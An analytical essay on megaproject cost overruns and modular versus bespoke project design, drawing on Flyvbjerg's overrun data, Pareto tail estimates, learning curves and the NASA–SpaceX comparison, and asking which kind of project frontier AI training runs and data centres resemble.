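# Modular and one-off megaprojects, and which of them frontier AI training resembles

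## What are megaprojects, modular designs and frontier training runs?

Megaprojects are very large, complex projects, by convention those that cost a billion dollars or more. Examples include high-speed railways, airports, hydroelectric dams, the Olympic Games, new aircraft and national health computer systems. Most go over budget, but some kinds do far worse than others. One possible explanation is whether builders assemble many copies of a standard unit or design something once, for one place. The companies that make the most capable AI models now spend sums of this size on data centres and the computations that run inside them, which raises the question of which kind of project theirs resemble.

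### Megaprojects and cost overrun

The billion-dollar threshold comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) adds that a megaproject takes many years to develop and build, involves many public and private parties, transforms its surroundings and affects millions of people. "Mega" means a million, and for over a century the largest projects did cost millions. But the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had pushed costs into the billions before the earliest use of "megaproject" recorded in dictionaries, in 1976.

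Megaprojects' size also makes them hard to manage. Flyvbjerg (2017) writes in *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* that delivering one means setting up, running and then dismantling a temporary organisation, often as big as a billion-dollar corporation. His "iron law" describes the usual result: "Over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again."

Cost overrun is actual cost divided by estimated cost, so 1 means on budget and 1.5 means 50% over. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, exclude inflation from both costs and use the estimate from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build.

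The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on the baseline, the estimate that the final cost is compared with. Suppose an early feasibility study prices a tunnel at $800 million. By the time the owner commits, the estimate has risen to $1 billion. Redesigns before the digging starts take it to $1.25 billion, and the tunnel ends up costing $1.5 billion, all in constant prices. Measured from the owner's commitment, the final cost is 1.5 times the estimate. An opponent of the tunnel who counts from the feasibility study gets almost 1.9, and a contractor who counts from the first day of digging gets 1.2.

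This happens with real projects. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides each project into the periods before and during construction. Costs rose by 19.7% on average between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, then fell by 4.5% during construction. A study that measured only from the start of construction would have found that the projects came in slightly under budget on average.

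Project managers have an obvious interest in the later baseline, but they can also fairly argue that they shouldn't have to answer for cost increases from before their time. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) describes a dispute with the managers of two crossings, the Great Belt link within Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden. They wanted to start from a budget drawn up after politicians had approved design changes and the managers' own companies had taken over. The reply is that overrun tests the information people had when they decided. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) acknowledges that estimates become more accurate as a project goes on, but keeps the early baseline because a later estimate could not have informed the decision. That seems right if the aim is to judge forecasts.

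The parties sometimes commit themselves to a project well before the formal decision to build it. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) points out that estimates at that earlier point are usually even lower, so the standard practice of measuring from the estimate at the formal decision can understate the overrun. AI developers rarely publish the budget they approved for a training run, so outsiders usually have no estimate to measure an overrun against.

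### Modules, bespoke designs and modular natives

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, two management scholars who studied how computer makers divide up their designs, define a module as a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another and only weakly on the parts of other units. This is the standard definition, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues adopt it. An engineer can redesign the inside of one module, such as a computer's disk drive, without changing the rest, as long as the new version follows the shared rules about plugs, voltages and sizes. Faults also tend to stay within one module, so a faulty drive can be replaced on its own.

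Modularity comes in degrees, from what Baldwin and Clark call perfect modularity to bespoke design, which is made for one place or purpose and built once, such as a shoe handmade for one customer. Most things fall in between. Roads and coal-fired power plants, for instance, have standard elements but also much that depends on the site. There is not yet a generally accepted way to measure modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort project types into two groups by judgement. The first group consists of projects built from what they call modular natives, building blocks that are modular from their conception, such as the shipping container, the Lego brick and the solar cell. This group contains solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines, and the second contains the other 19 types in their data.

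A solar farm is about as modular as a power station gets. Cells are repeated to make a panel, panels to make an array, and arrays to make the farm. When a panel fails, a technician replaces it. A farm with half its panels installed can already sell electricity, and an owner who wants more capacity can order more panels.

Most nuclear plants are bespoke. Engineers design the reactor, cooling, containment building and controls around one another and the site, so changing one can mean revising all the others. A plant can't generate electricity until all of these parts are built.

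Yet a nuclear plant contains many standard pipes, valves and pumps, the same building blocks that Flyvbjerg and colleagues name when they class pipelines as modular natives. Standard parts evidently do not make the whole modular. Modularity depends on how strongly the parts rely on one another once they are together, which is a reason for caution about any argument that AI training must be modular because it runs on thousands of identical chips.

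Modules can also be big. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, describes Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, where the basic unit is a "block" of the building that can begin operating as soon as it is complete. At the grand opening in July 2016, Tesla had finished three of 21 blocks and had been making home batteries in the first finished portion since 2015.

### Modular, repeated, or built on a platform

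Flyvbjerg's own first megaproject was a programme to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. He and an architect settled on three basic designs, and the slope of the mountainside determined which one a village got. Builders covered 19 districts in the first year or so, then repeated the process in others until they had reached all 75. In his 2021 paper, Flyvbjerg places "modular and replicable" projects at one end of a single axis and "bespoke and one-off" projects at the other. A single axis suits the schools programme, which was both modular and repeated. Other projects can have one of these properties without the other, and for AI the two have to be considered separately.

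A project is modular if it consists of many similar units, so a solar farm is modular even if its owner never builds another. A utility that builds a second reactor to an unchanged design has repeated a project, but neither reactor is modular. The second reactor's crew can learn from the first, but each reactor gives them only one chance to learn, while a solar farm's crew may get thousands at a single site.

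Successive products can also differ but share a base. Gawer and Cusumano (2013), in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation*, define an internal platform as a set of assets in a common structure from which a company can efficiently develop a stream of derivative products. (They distinguish it from an industry platform, such as the Windows operating system, on which outside firms build their own products. Here "platform" means the internal kind.) Baldwin and Woodard, in *The Architecture of Platforms*, describe the same arrangement as one in which certain components stay stable while others vary, across products or over time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Product Platforms in Software Development* gives the old example of the DC-3 airliner, whose makers produced passenger, cargo and troop-carrier versions on one set of subsystems.

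Someone who works from a platform reuses part of the last product and changes the rest. How much experience with the last product helps with the next one depends on how much of the next one is new, which the word "platform" does not specify.

### How developers make a frontier model

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. The standard therefore rises as more capable models come into use. A company that exactly repeated its training run from two years ago would get a working model but almost certainly not a frontier one, whereas a solar developer can build the same farm it built two years ago and still sell the electricity.

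Because the label moves, lawmakers tie it to something they can count, which is compute: the amount of calculation that goes into training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. European Union law draws a line at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York draw theirs at 10²⁶. (People also say "compute" for the chips themselves.) A common approximation for the first stage of training is

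compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the European threshold.

Developers begin by training small models to find out which methods and data work best before they pay for a large one. They usually compare the results by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is small if it gave a high probability to the token that actually follows. Magic, a company that works on AI for coding, gives an example in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained a series of models, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before. On private computer code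 held back from training, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. Magic then fitted a curve, known as a scaling law, through points like these and extended it to estimate the loss of a still larger run. The curve does not predict whether people will find the resulting model useful or safe.

Developers then begin the large run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages and notes that they overlap in practice. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what users want. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on selected examples and by applying reinforcement learning,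 which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The final training run consists of pretraining and post-training, but not the earlier experiments.

Testing and release come next, though testing starts during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" of the model from various points in training, and outside testers who examined different iterations. Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products: Fable for general use, with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos for vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

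### The data centre, the run and the series of runs

A new data centre and the model trained in it are quite different things, though news reports often treat them as one project. A data centre is a building project, with land, a power supply, cooling and chips, and its owner makes a final investment decision much as the owner of a factory would. A training run is a computation that occupies those chips for a while and produces a file of weights. If a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP keeps them all busy for about 29 days, after which the same chips are used for the next job.

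Training runs and data centres also do not correspond one to one. One data centre can host many runs and answer users' requests between runs, and some developers spread a single run over several data centres. Some developers rent their computing power from specialised providers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A single run does not fit the definition of a megaproject well. The same report, published in February 2026, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is below the threshold, and a pretraining run lasts weeks or months, well short of "many years". The data centres fit much better, since companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run their models. The whole series of runs through which one company produces successive models may also fit better, because it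 can last for years and its costs add up. However, nobody ever makes a single decision to build the series, and the organisation behind it does not disband when a model is finished.

The repeated unit in a solar farm is easy to identify. It is less clear what the repeated unit is in frontier AI, or whether there is one. The candidates are the chip, the hall full of chips, the training run, and the stock of code and methods that a company carries from one run to the next.

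## How much do large projects overrun, and do modular ones do better?

Which of these is the repeated unit matters only if projects made of repeated units turn out better. Most of the evidence that they do comes from one research group, Flyvbjerg's, and its database of finished projects. The database has grown from 258 transport projects in 2002 to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, and some of the group's early claims have held up better than others as it grew.

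### The evidence for the iron law

Researchers found large overruns long before anyone called them a law. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* cites a 1973 study that found an average overrun of a little over 50% on infrastructure, and a 1987 review of about 3,500 projects where overruns were generally between 40% and 200%.

Flyvbjerg reported in 2014 that nine in ten megaprojects go over budget, and that overruns had stayed high for 70 years on every continent with data. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than planned in real terms, Boston's "Big Dig" road tunnels 220% more and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more. Benefits also fall short of forecasts. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than estimated on average, and demand for them was 51.4% below forecast.

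Flyvbjerg also estimated that about one megaproject in a thousand succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits together, but the true rate should be higher. He assumed a success rate of one in ten for each and multiplied the three, which is correct only if they are independent. Delays raise costs, as he explains in the same paper, so a project that finishes on time is more likely than most to finish on budget.

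Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published data on project overruns in their 2023 book, *How Big Things Get Done*. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business, reports that 91.5% of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries went over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than 1% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits.

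Most projects in the database are probably not megaprojects, so the iron law now describes large projects in general. The 11,011 projects with comparable cost figures are worth $4.97 trillion in total, an average of about $450 million each, which is less than half the usual threshold for a megaproject.

### Nine in ten, or half?

In that cost sample, 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51%) went over budget. This is compatible with the book's 91.5%, which also counts projects that finished late but within budget. If both figures described the same projects, about 40% of those projects would have finished late but within budget. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sets of projects overlap but are not identical.

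IT projects also lower the share of projects that go over budget, because they make up nearly half of the cost sample and most of them stay within budget. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) reports that 59% of IT projects come in on or under budget, close to the 61% for solar farms. Without IT, about 60% of the projects in the cost sample would be over budget.

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) explains that the claim that nine in ten projects go over budget was rounded up from 86% of the original 258 transport projects. In the 2024 figures, which cover far more projects, the share is 58% for roads and 71% for rail. The average overrun has changed much less, falling from 20.4% in the 2014 paper to 15% in the newest data for roads, and from 44.7% to 39% for rail. The newer data therefore support the group's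 claim about the average overrun fairly well, but not its claim about how many projects overrun.

The average overrun is about 50%, even though only half of projects go over budget, because a minority go over by enormous amounts. IT is the extreme case. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun, while 18% exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter. Newer data show the same pattern. About 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, and according to Percival, who summarises the group's latest IT study in a newsletter, the average overrun among those is 453%. The average for all IT projects is 73%. This implies that the other 82% came in about 12% under budget on average, so the 18% account for the entire average overrun.

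### Modular natives against the rest

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used this cost sample in June 2026 to test whether modular projects do better. They took estimated and actual costs from owners' accounts, audits, official reports and academic research, and rejected interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles. They kept only project types with at least ten projects, which left 23 types across 126 countries. Most of the projects finished in this century. They measured overruns against the estimate at the final investment decision.

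| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 1.08 | 4.0% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7.1% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 9.6% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% |
| Fossil thermal power | 136 | 1.18 | 15.4% |
| Mining | 886 | 1.27 | 16.9% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27.2% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% |
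| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37.3% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2% |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0% |

The modular native group consists of 612 solar, transmission, wind and pipeline projects. Their mean overrun is 1.12, compared with 1.54 for the other 10,399 projects. Overruns were above 1.5 for 8.3% of the modular native projects and 18.7% of the rest.

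Modular projects stand out because they rarely go far over budget, though they often go over. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2024 figures, 55% of wind farms and 55% of pipelines exceed their budgets, a higher share than for IT projects.

### What alpha measures

To describe how far the worst projects go, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the upper tail of each group. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the standard form, which amounts to

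P(X > x) = (threshold / x)^α,

where X is the cost overrun, the threshold is the point at which the tail begins, and x is any value above it. The tail parameter α (alpha) controls how quickly large overruns become rare. It is 2.63 for the modular natives and 0.97 for the rest.

Once a project has reached the threshold, its chance of exceeding twice the threshold is (1/2)^α, which is about 16% for modular natives and 51% for other projects. Its chance of exceeding ten times the threshold is about one in 430 for modular natives and one in nine for other projects.

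If alpha is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. With an alpha of 2.63, overruns twice as large are about a sixth as common, so each doubling in size adds only about a third as much to the average as the one before. With an alpha of 0.97, they are slightly more than half as common, so each doubling adds slightly more than the last and the average grows without limit. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that modular natives carry predictable risk while the risk of other projects is "infinite".

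Nobody can overspend by an infinite amount, of course, and Chen and Wang begin with that objection. Their answer is that such a model can still fit the observed losses better than one with a finite mean. In practice it warns that an average taken from past projects may keep moving as more cases come in. The record for IT looks like this. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects, and the average is now 73% in 5,360. (The mix of projects may also have changed.)

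The two alphas are less certain than they look, because an estimate of alpha depends on where the tail begins. Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked for the tail among all projects over budget, but a Pareto curve with an alpha of 0.97 that began at 1 would put about two thirds of the comparison group's over-budget projects above 1.5. The true share is under 40%, so the fitted curve presumably begins higher up. If it begins at 1.5, the natives' alpha is based on 51 projects. The usual formula for the standard error, alpha divided by the square root of the number of projects, then gives a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 3.4 for the natives and 0.93 to 1.01 for the rest. The two groups would still differ clearly. But a finite variance requires an alpha above 2, and the natives' range includes lower values. An infinite mean requires an alpha of 1 or less, and the range for the rest includes higher values.

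A more serious problem is that the infinite mean seems to come from IT projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same 23 project types, found that only IT had an alpha of 1 or less; Percival gives its value as 0.92. IT also supplies about half of the comparison group's projects above 1.5. When several such distributions are mixed, the one with the lowest alpha supplies nearly all of the most extreme cases, so IT is probably the main reason the group's alpha is as low as 0.97. Dams and nuclear plants also overrun badly, but on this evidence their average overruns are finite.

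Alphas estimated from small samples can also change a lot. Budzier and Flyvbjerg note that an earlier study by their group fitted a distribution with an infinite mean to the Olympic Games. The companion study's finding about IT contradicts that result. With only about twenty Games in the sample, one or two extreme cases, such as Montreal in 1976, which went 720% over budget, can determine whether the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

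### Does modularity explain the gap?

The four types that Flyvbjerg and colleagues call modular natives are also the four with the lowest mean overruns. There are 8,855 ways to choose four types out of 23, so this match would be strong evidence that modular projects overrun less if the four were chosen without seeing the results. Choosing them afterwards would prove little, because the top four always beat the rest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues first rank the types, then remark that those at the top are modular, and only then sort them into groups. However, Flyvbjerg was already using the solar cell as his example of a repeatable block in 2021, and few people would dispute that solar farms are modular. Pipelines are more debatable, and they matter more to the result because they make up 437 of the 612 modular-native projects, compared with 41 for solar farms.

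The rows below show how the comparison changes when the project types are sorted differently. The first row gives the published comparison. The others are new calculations from the paper's own table, with each type weighted by its number of projects.

| Grouping | Mean, modular | Mean, rest | Above 1.5, modular | Above 1.5, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.12 | 1.54 | 8.3% | 18.7% |
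| Pipelines moved to the rest | 1.08 | 1.52 | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| Roads moved to the modular group | 1.14 | 1.64 | 9.6% | 20.9% |
| IT left out | 1.12 | 1.33 | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Roads moved and IT left out | 1.14 | 1.46 | 9.6% | 25.6% |

The modular group does better in every row. Leaving out IT cuts the gap between the means from 42 percentage points to 21 but hardly changes the share of projects above 1.5, so the claim that modular projects rarely go badly wrong is more reliable than any estimate of how much less they overrun on average.

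Roads are hard to fit into the theory. Their mean overrun is 1.15, almost the same as the 1.14 for pipelines, yet the two fall on opposite sides of the line. A road could be considered modular, since each kilometre is built much like the last, or it could be considered non-modular because it has to follow the terrain, in which case a project can do well without being modular. Deciding between these readings would require a measure of modularity that is independent of the results.

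IT projects are also hard to classify as modular or one-off. Software developers routinely reuse standard components, and Baldwin and Clark developed their account of modularity by studying computers. But in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2013 study, 24% of projects that installed standard software went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of all the IT projects. We would expect the opposite if standardisation protected IT projects from extreme overruns. Perhaps the buyers customised the software heavily, which would make the projects less standard than their label suggests.

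The longer list of project types in the 2024 Olympics study also includes battery storage and pumped hydro. Battery storage, which looks as modular as solar, had a mean overrun of 6%, though from only ten projects. Pumped hydro had a mean overrun of 11% across 36 projects, slightly better than wind farms and pipelines. A pumped hydro plant stores energy by moving water between two reservoirs. Its designers have to fit it to a particular landscape, so it may be the least modular type of power project with an overrun this low.

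Flyvbjerg and colleagues also report two figures that can't both be right for the difference in the share of projects above 1.5: a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 4.55 and a p-value below 0.001. (The test compares the groups by rank, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike.) With two groups, a statistic of 4.55 gives a p-value of about 0.03, and a p-value below 0.001 would need a statistic above 10.8. The mistake probably doesn't matter much, because a direct comparison of the two shares (51 of 612 projects against 1,942 of 10,399) gives a p-value far below 0.001. However, that comparison assumes that the projects are independent and that the groups were fixed in advance, and the second assumption is doubtful.

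Even a perfectly measured gap might have other causes, such as project size. Average costs range from $35 million to $19.5 billion across the types. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked that their findings on overruns held across project size, duration and year of completion, but acknowledge that they did so mainly for the 23 separate types and not for the comparison between natives and the rest. Size alone doesn't seem to determine overruns, at least for the Olympics. The Winter Games are much smaller than the Summer Games, but Budzier and Flyvbjerg found no statistically significant difference between their overruns.

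Duration may matter more. Average durations in the sample range from one to 14 years. Flyvbjerg's 2014 paper cites a study of major construction projects in which each extra year was associated with 4.64 percentage points more cost overrun, and the 2013 study of public IT found 4.2 points. At the construction rate, a project that took nine years longer would overrun by about 42 points more, as much as the whole gap between modular natives and the rest. But it would be wrong simply to subtract this effect from the gap, since a solar farm may be quick to build because it is modular, in which case speed is part of how modularity helps.

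A technology's maturity can also lower overruns, even without modularity. Road builders, for example, have long experience of what roads cost. Solar has benefited instead from costs that fell by about 90% in a decade, or roughly a fifth each year. An owner who budgeted at last year's panel prices and bought the panels this year would have had money left over. Repetition in panel factories helped bring those prices down, but any project that buys from a fast-improving industry can benefit in this way, including a bespoke one.

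Ground conditions also affect some projects more than others. Tunnels, dams and nuclear waste stores depend on the surrounding rock, and engineers may not know its condition until they dig, whereas a solar farm sits mostly on the surface. Comparing modular and bespoke versions of the same kind of project on similar sites would help separate the effect of modularity from that of the ground, but the 2026 study has no such comparison.

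Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn against fully accepting a theory based on one study and one dataset, and ask others to repeat the test with better data. They would like to add more modular project types, including data centres, which are not among the 23 types studied. They also want more Chinese projects. They present modular natives as a main reason for China's industrial success, but only 141 of the 11,011 projects are in China.

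### The dispute over baselines and causes

The fiercest criticism of the group's work concerns the older transport data. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the 2002 study of 258 projects, which had blamed underestimated costs on delusion and deception by planners and promoters. They objected to its baseline, sample, and explanation, among other things. The 2018 paper by Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors is a reply.

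Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring overrun from the decision to build inflates it, and wanted to measure from the budget at the award of the construction contract instead. The reply accepts this later baseline for judging contractors, but not for judging the decision itself. The later baseline would also narrow the gap between modular and other projects if bespoke designs change most between the decision to build and the contract, because it would remove more of their overrun than of a solar farm's. Flyvbjerg and colleagues published the 2026 comparison only with overrun measured from the final investment decision.

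Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui complained that the sample of 258 projects was too small and not representative, and dismissed "nine out of ten" as a "factoid". The reply concedes that the sample is not representative but argues that it understates overruns, because owners with bad records are less likely to share them. The reply also cites an earlier study by Love and his co-authors, in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects went over budget, even measured from the contract. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had quoted a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, that most Australian projects finish close to their announced costs. The reply points out that the report assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects without early cost data. Among the 51 projects with hand-collected data, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun was 52%.

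The five studies of American state highways that the critics called larger and more reliable are also poor comparisons. Their projects cost a few million dollars each on average, compared with $349 million in the 2002 sample, and two of the five studies deliberately selected projects with overruns.

The reply is convincing on most of this, except its claim that probably more than 86% of transport projects go over budget. The group's own later figures for roads and rail are well below that. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui were right to distrust "nine out of ten" as a general rule, though their evidence against it was poor.

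The disagreement over what causes overruns has been harder to settle. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the root cause is planners' behaviour, because planners are too optimistic or deliberately understate costs to win approval. They say a realistic estimate would have allowed for changes in scope and the complexity of projects. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to underestimate the cost and duration of their own plans, consists of methodological artefacts. They also accused its supporters of using it to explain almost everything that happens in a project.

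Cost overrun figures alone can't settle this, because different causes can produce the same ratio. A project that costs 1.5 times its budget may have had a dishonest budget, a careless one, a contractor who performed badly, or an owner who added features halfway through. Solar's ratio of 1.01 may be low because solar farms are easy to build, or because they are easy to price, since their owners can look up what hundreds of similar farms cost.

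### Cost is not speed

Nearly all of this evidence is about cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also collected data on schedules and benefits, but their 2026 test of modular natives covers only cost, so it has no figures for how late the 612 natives or the other projects finished.

Most evidence on delay covers particular types of project. In preliminary results from Flyvbjerg's 2014 paper, dams took 45% longer than planned on average. The typical public IT project in the 2013 study kept to its budget but took 24% longer than expected. Among the 1,471 IT projects in the 2011 study, the worst sixth ran almost 70% over schedule, with an average cost overrun of 200%.

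Modular projects may well also finish on time more often, since long projects tend to have larger cost overruns, but a good record on one measure doesn't guarantee a good record on the other. The Olympic Games have an average cost overrun of 159% in the 2024 study, yet they have started late only once, when the pandemic delayed Tokyo 2020. Organisers can't move the opening date and have little freedom to cut events, so when something goes wrong they spend more money.

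## Why does repetition help, and when does it fail to?

Repetition may explain why solar farms have a good record on cost, and it can help in several ways. A builder who makes the same unit many times can learn from each one, try out ideas cheaply, confine mistakes to one unit, finish before outside events cause much trouble, and use the first units while still building the rest. A project can get some of these benefits without the others, and some projects repeat a design without getting any.

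### Learning from unit to unit

In the 1930s the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright observed that each time the total output of aircraft doubled, the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by 20%. Wright's law extends this pattern to the cost of other products:

cost(n) = cost(1) × n^(−b)

Here cost(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and a larger b means that cost falls faster. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives this rate as 1 − 2^(−b), so a rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

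Flyvbjerg and colleagues put typical learning rates between 5% and 30%. The table applies the formula to three rates and gives the cost of later units as a share of the first unit's cost.

| Learning rate | 3rd unit | 10th unit | 100th unit | 1,024th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| 10% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 70% | 48% | 23% | 11% |

At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings bring the cost of the 1,024th unit down to about 11% of the first unit's. In a series of only three, the last unit still costs about 70% as much as the first, and the average cost across all three is 83% of the first unit's.

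Wright's law describes a correlation between experience and cost, but experience may not be what lowers the cost. If production grows and costs fall, each at a steady percentage rate, the figures will fit the law whatever is driving costs down. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), production has usually grown so smoothly that it is hard to separate the effect of experience from a simple trend over time. This matters to a buyer because, if costs fall with time, waiting works as well as building.

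Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the 90% fall in the cost of solar panels over the past decade to a 20% learning rate, with production doubling about every three years. But at that pace production doubles only three or four times in a decade, which at 20% each would cut the cost by about half. Either production grew much faster than that, or something besides experience, such as research or cheaper materials, accounted for much of the fall.

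Theory also gives a reason to expect modular products to improve faster. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each of which affects some others. Engineers try a change to one component, adjust the components that depend on it, and keep the result only if the whole cluster becomes cheaper. The bigger the cluster, the less often a change succeeds. In the simplest version of the model, the learning exponent b equals 1/d, where d is the number of components in a cluster. The learning rate is then 50% for a component that affects no others, 21% for a cluster of three, and 7% for a cluster of ten. Real products are more complicated, but the model explains why nuclear plants, where one change can force many others, might get cheaper more slowly than solar panels.

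### Cheap trials, contained errors and early results

Repetition also limits the damage from a single failure. Planet Labs, a company that photographs the Earth from space, builds "Dove" satellites that weigh ten pounds and cost less than a million dollars each, including launch and operation. In 2014 a rocket exploded with 26 of them on board. Flyvbjerg reports that the loss hardly affected the business, because nine other launches had succeeded and the company could quickly build replacements. A space agency that loses its only copy of a large spacecraft may have to wait a decade for another.

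When a project is made up of many units, their errors can also partly cancel out. Suppose a project has 100 units, and the cost of each is uncertain by 30% (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by only 3%, because the percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of units. But units that share a design or a supplier tend to go wrong together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the total is uncertain by about 15%, and adding more units hardly reduces that. Modularity therefore protects a project much better against local accidents than against a flaw in the module, which every unit will share, so it is important to test the first few units before ordering the rest.

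Short projects have less time to run into bad luck. Saïd Business School at Oxford, where Flyvbjerg worked, gives his example of a pandemic that comes once a century. A project that takes 10 to 15 years has a 10–15% chance of encountering one, while a three-year project has a 3% chance. An owner who splits a 15-year programme into five consecutive short projects is just as likely to encounter a pandemic at some point. But only one of the five will be under construction when it hits, and the owner can delay the ones that haven't started.

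The Nepal schools had most of these advantages. A review for the Norwegian foreign ministry found that the first 40 districts had gained classroom space for about 300,000 students, and that the government was eager to finance a second stage. Children could use each school as soon as it was ready, and donors could see results before they paid for more. Japan's Monju nuclear reactor had no comparable advantages. Construction began in 1986, and a fire shut the plant within months of its opening in 1995. The government gave up in 2016, after spending $12 billion on a reactor that had reportedly generated electricity for one hour.

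Flyvbjerg credits the success in Nepal mainly to modularity and speed. But he is judging his own programme, which also had plentiful funding, strong support from the education ministry and a simple product. We can't tell from one case which of these factors mattered most.

### Fast and slow, modular and bespoke

In his 2021 paper, Flyvbjerg uses a grid of modularity and speed to define four types of "scale-up", his term for growing a venture.

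| | Bespoke, one-off | Modular, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | "Forced": low quality (Olympic venues) | "Smart": success (Nepal schools) |
| **Slow** | "Dumb": waste (Monju, Channel Tunnel) | "Fumbled": missed opportunity (a discount chain that opened 16 British shops in three years while rivals opened hundreds) |

Forced scale-up means building a bespoke design quickly because of pressure from a politician or manager, or to meet a fixed date. Flyvbjerg considers it worse than the slow kind because it wastes money faster. He contrasts it with the Nepal programme, whose planners finished the designs before construction began and then went quickly by repeating them. Builders under a deadline often start before the design is complete, which makes wrong decisions more likely.

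The grid is useful as a warning but not very good at predicting results. Flyvbjerg's examples of forced scale-up include China's high-speed railways. Between 2005 and 2008, China built as many miles of them as Europe had in two decades. He points to trains running below their planned speeds and a 2011 collision that killed 40 people. By 2026, he and his colleagues were listing high-speed rail among the industries that China dominates because it is good at scaling up. If the same network can go in either box of the grid, people probably choose the box after seeing how the project turned out.

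The Apollo programme doesn't fit well either. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) calls it a one-off. It was fast, with astronauts in orbit seven years after President Kennedy announced it, and it landed people on the Moon six times. But it cost about $150–160 billion in today's money, and the landings stopped when the money ran out. A bespoke project done in a hurry may therefore produce excellent results but be too expensive to continue.

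### NASA and SpaceX

Classrooms and solar panels are mature technologies. Ansar and Flyvbjerg tested whether repetition also helps with difficult new ones by comparing 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 by SpaceX. They describe NASA's strategy as bespoke and SpaceX's as platform-based.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost overrun | 90.0% (118 missions) | 1.1% (16 missions) |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
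| Share over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Mean time from decision or contract to launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57.2% (122 missions) | 39.8% (15 missions) |
| Share late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |

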